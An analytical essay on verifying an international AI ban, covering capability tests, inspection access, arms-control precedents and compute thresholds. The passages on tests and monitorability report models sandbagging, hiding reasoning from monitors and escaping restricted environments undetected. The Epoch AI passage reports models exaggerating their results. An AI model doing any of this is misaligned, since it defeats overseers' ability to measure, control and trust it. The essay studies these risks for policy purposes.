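Evaluators sometimes conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, usually by combining several kinds of evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and found it inadequate. The argument relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any key field.

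That last piece of evidence depended on many outsiders having used the model for some time. Inspectors would have no such record for a model that a defence ministry had kept to itself.

### Gains after the test

A test result applies to a model with the tools and computing power that the evaluators gave it, and all of these can change soon afterward. This is a particular problem for the American bill, which also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach its threshold.

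Better tools and scaffolding can make a model more capable after it has been tested. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports an internal Anthropic survey of 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model than Opus 4.6. One researcher thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. The sample was small, and Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after further discussion. But if the four were right, the results of even a thorough inspection could be out of date within three months, with no change to the model's weights.

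More computing at the time of use can also improve a model's results, since a developer can run the model for longer or run thousands of copies and select the best result. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing with their own models as outsiders do. That is a loose figure from a social media post, but even a hundredfold difference would be far more than most test budgets could cover.

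Further training can add abilities for much less than the cost of the original training. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveyed improvements that developers make after initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of them raised scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Extra training of this kind typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original run. These figures come from older models and particular benchmarks, so they cannot be applied directly to a 2026 model.

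Inspectors could allow for these gains by setting the test threshold well below the banned level. For instance, if they expected a year of improvements to double a model's time horizon, they would enforce a 40-hour limit at 20 hours. They would have to guess at future engineering to set the margin, and the lower threshold would prohibit some models that never reach 40 hours. A state could reasonably object that this is unfair, but it would be hard to give the word "easily" any effect without a margin.

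### Models that recognise tests

Unlike chemical samples, current models can often detect that they are being tested, and some change their behaviour when a situation looks like a test. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, its score will understate its capability. Its developer may have trained it to do this, or it may do so for reasons of its own.

A model may detect that it is being tested and still perform at its full ability. The possibility of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly weakens the evidence from tests in which a model doesn't show the prohibited capability. If a model breaks into a secure network in front of inspectors, it has that ability, whether or not it detected the test.

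*Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. IAPS also warns that developers have used models to help debug the software used to evaluate those same models. Inspectors would want to build and run that software without help from the model they are testing.

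A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, published evidence of this in December 2026. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In the main study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

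*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that models can solve harder problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over very long texts. In simulated escapes from a restricted computing environment, recent models more often got out without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In nearly every run of one pre-release test, a model considered whether it was being evaluated.

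AISI ran the escape test on a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and the reported success rate excludes the majority of runs, in which the model refused. This is the right way to measure ability, but it gives little indication of how often a model would try to escape in ordinary use. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning. A treaty inspector could rely on monitoring more for a month-long research project than for a short examination.

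AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself, and OpenAI's research supports this view. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pre-training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, while some later training increases its control over what it writes. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, inspectors would be less able to tell whether a low score is genuine just as models approached the prohibited level.

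### Does a current model greatly accelerate AI research?

Two studies from autumn 2026 are directly relevant to the American bill's clause against systems that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR studied how fast a company was improving its models, and Epoch AI tested what models could discover on their own.

METR got an unusually close look inside a frontier developer for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

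The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

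METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On that estimate, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval.

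*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study that tested whether a model could make a discovery by itself. The researchers chose a recent human invention, a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

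Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and a fair comparison reduced this to 15 per cent. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Both models exaggerated their results and originality in their reports, so the researchers had to check everything by hand.

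The training data of newer models probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, apparently from memory, but still didn't match the original. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, but noted that models were doing far better than they would have a year earlier.

A prosecutor under the American bill would cite METR, which reported that Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, mostly because of AI. Most people would call that a great acceleration. The defence would cite Epoch AI, since a system that achieves 15 per cent of one paper's gain hardly automates the field. It could also quote METR's finding that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

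The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. METR measured something close to the combined output of a team using a model, and Epoch AI measured a model working alone. A model that can't run a research project alone may still double a good team's output by writing code, running experiments overnight and catching mistakes. The clause joins its two verbs with "or", so a prosecutor needs to prove only one of them. On these numbers, a current frontier model probably falls under "greatly accelerate" but probably not under "automate".

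Each side could also attack the other's evidence. The defence could point out that the bill refers to the capacity of a system, while METR studied a company with skilled staff, enormous computing resources and unreleased models. Inspectors would need the company's records to repeat METR's study, but only the model to repeat Epoch AI's experiment. A prosecutor would say that Epoch AI's experiment recorded one failure at one task, which gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Its budget of 3,000 chip-hours was also tiny by a frontier developer's standards, since a data centre with 100,000 chips uses that much in less than two minutes.

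Attributing progress to AI is harder still when the company controls the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's judgement may well be right, but a foreign government could not check it from the published version. A treaty finding would need a record that other parties could examine.

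A numerical threshold would not settle disputes either. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. This is much more precise than "greatly accelerate", but people who have studied the evidence still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks it already has.

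In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

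No current measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If criminal liability or a treaty violation began at exactly 2, the outcome would depend on which models the analysts included and which months they chose as the baseline.

### Tests as an alarm

Advocates of a ban can accept nearly all of this and still want inspectors to run tests. Scher lists evaluations among the ways to monitor declared AI companies, but only for detecting "unexplained capability gains". Inspectors using a test this way need to know whether a model can do more than it could last time and whether anyone can explain why, not the most it could ever do.

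The method suits a halt particularly well because scores should stay roughly level. Under the agreement Scher has in mind, companies would stop frontier research but could keep serving existing models. Inspectors could keep a sealed copy of each declared model and test it beside the current version, with the same tools and amount of compute. If both copies improve, the likely reason is better elicitation. If only the current version improves, somebody has probably changed its weights, and the inspectors can ask for the training records.

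An episode from 2026 shows what such an alarm might look like. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on the company's capability index. Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above that trend, within the margin of error, but Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed the jump to human research rather than AI assistance but did not share details. The company had no duty to explain further, but a treaty could require it to show inspectors what the research was after a gap of that size.

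False alarms would be common at first. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's task rose largely because the answer was probably in its training data, so the rise is weak evidence that it can do original research. Inspectors would therefore need secret tasks and a regular supply of new ones. The tasks would also have to be hard, because if a model already gets nearly everything right, its score can't rise enough to set off an alarm.

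Repeated testing is much less effective as an alarm against deliberate cheating. A model that deliberately underperforms will show flat scores, and a developer can leave its improved version off the list of declared models. Repeated testing is more likely to catch gains that a developer didn't notice, or noticed and hoped to explain away. The British draft makes "material improvement" an offence but lacks a baseline for measuring it. Repeated testing would give a court that baseline, provided inspectors began recording scores before the improvement.

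## Giving foreign inspectors access to models, and what it costs a state

Inspectors who want to test a rival power's model need permission from a government that probably regards the model as a military and commercial asset. More access helps them judge compliance but also lets them take more information home. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security trade-off. It warns that states may resist verification because they fear for the security of their systems or resent outsiders governing their domestic affairs.

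### Four grades of access

The most limited access a host state can offer is an interface where inspectors type in questions and read the model's answers, from their own offices if necessary. They learn what the model will do for an ordinary customer, but not which model is answering, whether the host has a stronger one, or what this one could do without its safeguards. The host reveals little that customers can't already see, but there is some risk that a rival will use the answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants US agencies to help American companies counter this practice.

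Inspectors learn more from supervised tests on the host's premises, where they can ask staff to switch off the safeguards and help with elicitation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties with such tests: making sure that the host presents the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. The host exposes its building, staff and equipment. It also shows a rival how well its model can hack, which a defence ministry would normally keep secret, and how outsiders might manipulate the model. The inspectors risk revealing secrets of their own, since a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may contain sensitive information about such weapons. A host that sees the questions can train its model to fail them.

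Training records and code let inspectors check the developer's account of how it made the model. They might find that someone deliberately trained a prohibited skill that the tests missed. Scher and colleagues suggest that reviewers look through training data for dangerous tasks such as automating AI research. Disclosing these records and code may harm a company more than disclosing anything else except the weights. An inspector wouldn't have to copy anything, because a better training method may consist of a few ideas that a specialist can remember. A leak would also undermine the ban, since the inspector's government could use those ideas to build a stronger model with fewer chips.

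With a copy of the weights, inspectors could run the model for months on their own machines, train it further and study its internal workings. No other kind of access lets them try as hard to draw out its capabilities as a determined violator would. But unlike a state that lets arms inspectors measure a missile, the host would in effect be giving the model away, and it could never be sure of getting every copy back.

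The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids giving governments one another's model weights. Staff of the treaty's technical body would run the tests, either at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. Governments might learn which tests had taken place and receive a summary, but they could use another country's model only with its owner's permission. The draft makes one large exception, which is that the body's director-general could share detailed information with governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A state would therefore have to trust an international official to decide when the danger justified revealing its secrets, and many governments would find that harder to accept than the tests themselves.

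### What British inspectors could demand

Clause 25 of ControlAI's draft bill ("Challenge inspections") shows how much access a government might want when it is the inspector. In arms control, a challenge inspection follows an accusation by another state, but here the Home Secretary would order one against a company or person in Britain. The Home Secretary would need no suspicion to inspect suppliers and developers that already have monitoring duties under the bill, but would need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence before inspecting anyone else. The clause sets no notice period and doesn't require a judge's warrant, although inspectors would have to come at a reasonable time and stay out of private homes.

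Once inside, inspectors could examine equipment and records, demand explanations and copy any data they found. They could require access to any AI system, operate it themselves and make the staff help them. Model weights are data, so the power to copy arguably covers them too. If so, the clause would give inspectors all four grades of access.

Inspectors could also order the developer not to watch or record a test, except when strictly necessary for technical help. The developer could not keep or disclose the questions or the detailed results. The Home Secretary could release only broad conclusions that revealed nothing about the method. These rules would help keep the tests secret and therefore usable.

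They would be difficult to enforce on the developer's own computers, because the servers have to process every question and can log it. Unless inspectors controlled the machines, they would be relying on the threat of up to two years in prison. The developer could also fairly complain that it might learn its model had failed without learning how, and so could not look for a mistake. In a prosecution that could end in life imprisonment, its lawyers would ask to see the evidence.

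Suppose a treaty gave Chinese officials the same power. They could arrive at a London laboratory without notice, copy its data, test its best model with no British observer present, and give the British government only a one-line conclusion. Any British government would be very unlikely to agree to this, and Beijing would be very unlikely to admit British officials on the same terms.

The draft doesn't clearly impose these inspections on the British state either. The parts containing the prohibitions and the precursor rules expressly bind the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces. The part containing the inspection powers has no such clause, and British courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown unless it says so or necessarily implies it. An inspector might therefore have no right to enter a Ministry of Defence laboratory, where a rival state would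 want to look. The draft calls only for arrangements in the future treaty that give "a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance".

Scher and colleagues make larger concessions to national security. Their treaty would allow sensitive sites to rely more on automated monitoring and give foreigners less physical access. They acknowledge that other parties might consider this unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would also have a reason to put its project at one of these sites.

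The draft treaty's challenge inspections would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Both the inspected country and the country requesting the inspection would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. These terms make the treaty easier for the two leading AI powers to sign, but they also weaken it against those powers, which are the states best able to break it. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting separate American and Chinese verification efforts, which would receive everything the technical body learned.

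### Managed access at chemical sites

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The convention is much tougher on the accused state than their proposal is. Its executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

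The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the timetable and the host's rights. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its point of entry. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. The two sides can spend up to 72 hours of that time negotiating the site's boundary. A host given the minimum warning could keep inspectors out for about five days after learning the location if it used all the time allowed.

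Inside the boundary, the two sides negotiate what the convention calls managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The host must allow as much access as it can. Where it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing illegal is there. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

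According to War on the Rocks, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also sometimes limit what their instruments reveal by using "blinding software" that reports only whether a given chemical is present. The host can then prove that it has no sarin without disclosing what its factory makes.

Managed access works in a chemical plant because most of what the host covers up has nothing to do with the inspection. In an AI laboratory, inspectors come to examine the computers, so logging the machines off would defeat the purpose of the visit. A five-day delay would also give the host far too long to remove a model. Chemical residues can stay in soil and pipework, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Someone could carry that drive out, because the convention's rules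 exempt people leaving the site, and their private cars, from searches.

Scher and colleagues would shorten the wait to 24 hours and let officials search anyone who leaves. Staff could still send a model abroad over data cables, which their article on these inspections doesn't mention. Removing thousands of chips in a day would be much harder, so a challenge inspection is better suited to finding an undeclared data centre than a hidden model.

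No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States accused Iran of violations but never requested one, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounts in a paper on the risk that an unused right will lose credibility. The US government still believes that Iran has a chemical weapons programme, according to a November 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*.

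Syria gave other members an even stronger reason to use the procedure. In April 2018 a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. The United States, Britain and France responded with missile strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. The Arms Control Association (2021) has also urged governments to set a precedent by using the procedure.

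Their reluctance is understandable. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence, and it may retaliate with its own request. Members also have gentler options. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of failures to implement the convention through measures including informal clarification and technical assistance. An optimist could conclude that the threat of a challenge inspection works well enough without anyone carrying it out.

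But these methods didn't uncover everything in Syria. The Assad government kept part of its arsenal after joining the convention in 2013 and declaring its stockpile. In May 2026, after that government had been overthrown, OPCW inspectors working with the new authorities confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post. An AI inspectorate might also have to wait for a friendlier government, and a ban on superintelligence could fail long before then.

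An inspectorate also depends on its members for money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million ($91 million), largely because the United States had not paid its share. The organisation said it might have to pause the destruction of weapons in Syria. At 2025 prices, its annual budget would buy only about 3,000 H100 chips, so an AI inspectorate that ran its own tests would probably need far more money from the same governments.

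### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no means of verification. Rosenberg writes in *Allergic Reaction* that this weakness became evident almost immediately as biotechnology advanced. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and site visits. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise.

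On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that he had ruled out the text "even with changes". The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still had no verification protocol two decades later.

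The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) explains the American objections to the protocol at length. The main one was that inspections would not catch cheats. The United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. Almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, in a list that kept changing.

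Mahley contrasted biology with chemistry, where economics confines production of key ingredients to a limited number of recognisable plants, so an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. In biology, he said, members would declare an almost random selection of sites and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be building weapons.

Mahley also objected to what the visits would reveal. The United States had the largest biological defence programme of any country at the talks, and full declarations could show an enemy where its defences were weak. But if countries could leave out the sensitive parts, a violator could hide its work the same way. Companies could lose trade secrets through details that looked harmless, such as a plant's capacity or the arrangement of its equipment. If a company used its right to conceal such details, foreign governments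 or competitors could treat that as a sign of guilt, and the company might have to reveal the secret to prove its innocence.

The dispute was partly about trade. Some delegations wanted members to drop their separate export controls on biological technology once the protocol took effect, but the United States refused. China could well make a similar demand about American controls on AI chips.

Frontier AI currently resembles chemistry in the number of sites to inspect. The largest training runs need big, recognisable data centres, and most of the companies that matter are in the United States and China, so inspectors would not spend their time in irrelevant countries. This answers Mahley's central objection as long as dangerous models need that much hardware. If a small laboratory could one day train one, inspectors would face the problem he described in biology.

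Secrecy is at least as difficult a problem for AI as it is for biology. A model can be both a company's most valuable product and part of a country's defences. The objection about covering things up is especially strong here, because even an honest developer has good reason to hide its training methods from competitors. If a treaty let the parties presume a violation whenever a host refused access, as Baker and colleagues suggest, that developer would have to choose between losing its secrets and looking guilty. The rule needs to give hosts another way to show compliance, such as the alternative evidence that the chemical convention allows.

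### Who gets in today

Governments already test frontier models, but mainly with the developers' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart, now called AISI, jointly tested models from both companies. A government can therefore examine another country's most advanced models, at least when the two countries are close allies and the companies agree.

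METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and looked further into the company's records than testers do in an ordinary model test. But Anthropic had agreed to let METR in, and a foreign inspectorate would need a right to enter.

The US government has more power over American companies than any foreign inspector is likely to get. The Institute for Progress notes that the government restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because of what the model could do. The institute also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) at least $84 million a year. That is nearly as much as the OPCW's entire budget, even though the center works mostly with American companies.

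Rival states have barely begun to give each other access to their models. The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, and the Institute for Progress recommends using it to prepare verification measures. It also urges American intelligence agencies to collect more information about foreign AI, and Congress to tighten controls on chips and the machines that make them. Those two recommendations may make Chinese officials more wary of granting access.

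### Inspecting a model without seeing everything

Several technologies might let a host prove compliance without showing inspectors its secrets. Confidential computing is the closest to practical use. Recent AI chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The host would supply the model, and the inspectors would supply the test questions. Both sides would examine the code that combined them and receive only the final result, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes. Scher and Thiergart propose verifying that the host supplied the right model by checking that its code and weights match those the host trained or put into service. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the file.

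This would solve the British bill's problem with servers that log the questions, but only if the protection held. The UN board and Scher and Thiergart both doubt that existing chips could withstand the full resources of a state, and the host would have the machine in its own building. The test would also be worse, because good evaluators change their approach as they learn about a model, which is hard when both sides must approve the code in advance. A fingerprint also cannot reveal a second model that the host never declared.

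A neutral data centre would take the building out of the host's control. The UN board suggests the parties could jointly build and guard one. The host would then have to send its weights to a place its rival had helped to build, and each side would want to check the chips for hidden back doors. China would have particular reason to worry if the chips were American designs made in Taiwan. Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that governments would have to start early. The Institute for Progress proposes a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify the work, and expects it to take several prototypes.

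Automated inspectors would extend the idea behind the OPCW's blinding software. A trusted AI system would read the host's training records and code, report only something like "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory erased. It could examine far more material than a human team and would retain no trade secrets afterwards. But deciding whether a project "greatly accelerates" AI research takes more judgement than detecting sarin. The parties would have to agree on who built the inspector, and be confident that nobody had trained it to favour one side and that the host couldn't deceive it with doctored records. Erasing its memory would also make any mistakes hard to find. Scher and Thiergart think such systems could be very useful, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

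More ambitious designs would build verification into the chips, so that the hardware could confirm facts about a computation while keeping the computation's contents private. The UN board found that experts disagreed on whether this could work between hostile states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

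None of these technologies is mature, according to the Institute for Progress, which reports that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They remained hopeful because greater access, such as physical inspections, can often replace missing technology. But that access brings back the drawbacks the technology was supposed to avoid. A treaty signed soon would have to depend on inspectors being physically present, and governments would have to accept more exposure than if they waited for better tools.

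States that agreed to a complete halt might find that exposure a little easier to accept, because a stolen training method is worth less while the treaty prevents anyone from building a stronger model. But the weights of existing models would keep their commercial and military value, and a state that expected the treaty to fail would still guard its methods closely.

A government would also want to know how well the tools resist cheating. The Institute for Progress proposes a contest in which teams, perhaps including national AI institutes, would run real AI work on small clusters of chips under mock agreements. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected, or for proving that another team had broken one. If the cheating teams kept winning, governments would learn that the tools could be beaten before relying on them for their security.

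## Using training compute as a stand-in for capability

A treaty can avoid measuring capability by limiting something developers need to produce it. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as an "available proxy". Developers have to plan how much compute to use, so inspectors can check the planned amount and refuse permission before the model exists.

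According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a limit on training compute works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips to train and models below the limit are harmless. Whether they stay harmless depends on how closely capability follows compute, and that relationship changes every year.

### Counting the operations

Developers estimate the compute for a training run with a simple formula:

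C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, learned from about 14.8 trillion tokens and uses about 37 billion parameters for each one:

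6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token. An inspector who mistakenly counted all of them would get about 6 × 10^25 operations, 18 times the correct figure, so a treaty has to specify which parameters count. It also has to specify how to count low-precision operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts them in full, so a developer can't lower the count by using less precise arithmetic.

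Inspectors can separately estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. At half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, whereas 10,000 would reach 10^24 in 28 hours. If the chips did far more work than the declared model required, the developer may have trained something else as well.

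### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, data and a FLOP estimate, and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run started. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the treaty.

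The draft also bans superintelligence itself, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could never test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, inspectors would apply the FLOP limits instead of the definition.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and it leaves some margin for algorithms to improve. They admit nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The limit is slightly below what developers used for several strong models of 2025, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

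The monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The limit on further training is meant for models whose weights are already public, because a treaty cannot recall every copy but can restrict how much more anyone trains them.

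GPT-4 used at least ten times the proposed maximum training compute and is far from superintelligent, so the limit would prohibit many harmless models. The drafters accept this and would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. A verifier has more reason to worry about a dangerous model that stays under the limit.

Training compute is a better guide to capability among the strongest models than among weaker ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens 2026) attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in MMLU-Pro benchmark scores at the frontier to training compute. But among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. With a gap that large, one developer could use 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took another developer 6 × 10^25. The MIRI draft would stop work at the frontier and leave developers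 competing on smaller models, where compute is a poorer guide to capability.

### How fast the limit drifts

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit permits stronger models every year. To hold capability constant, the limit has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach it. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, the limit has to fall 243-fold in five years, from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21. That is below the level at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring, and 16 H100s could do that much training in three days.

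The factor of three comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. The MIRI draft relies on it, and later researchers compare their results with it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a newer best guess of a factor of about ten a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

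Studies that train models under controlled conditions produce lower figures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from such experiments to a factor of about 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used small models and found a factor of 1.57 a year from 2019 to 2025.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Cut needed over five years | What remains of a 10^24 limit |
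|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | about 10-fold | 10^23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 41-fold | 2 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 243-fold | 4 × 10^21 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 100,000-fold | 10^19 |
| MIRI, upper figure | 60 | 780 million-fold | 10^15 |

Negotiators could not write a schedule of cuts from these numbers. The larger numbers are also hard to believe over five years, because a single H100 performs 10^19 operations in under three hours. Ho warns that all such estimates depend on sparse data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

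Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figures describe catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing score falls. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and learn from the outputs of stronger models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier. A project to build the first superintelligence would have no stronger model to learn from, so the catch-up figures may overstate how quickly the compute it needs would fall. They are more relevant to precursor abilities such as hacking, which current models already have.

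### Whether a limit would slow its own drift

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the training run. They trained small language models, removed improvements such as newer optimisers one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. After adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, they found a total gain of under 100-fold for small models between 2012 and 2023. Ho's 2024 study had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period.

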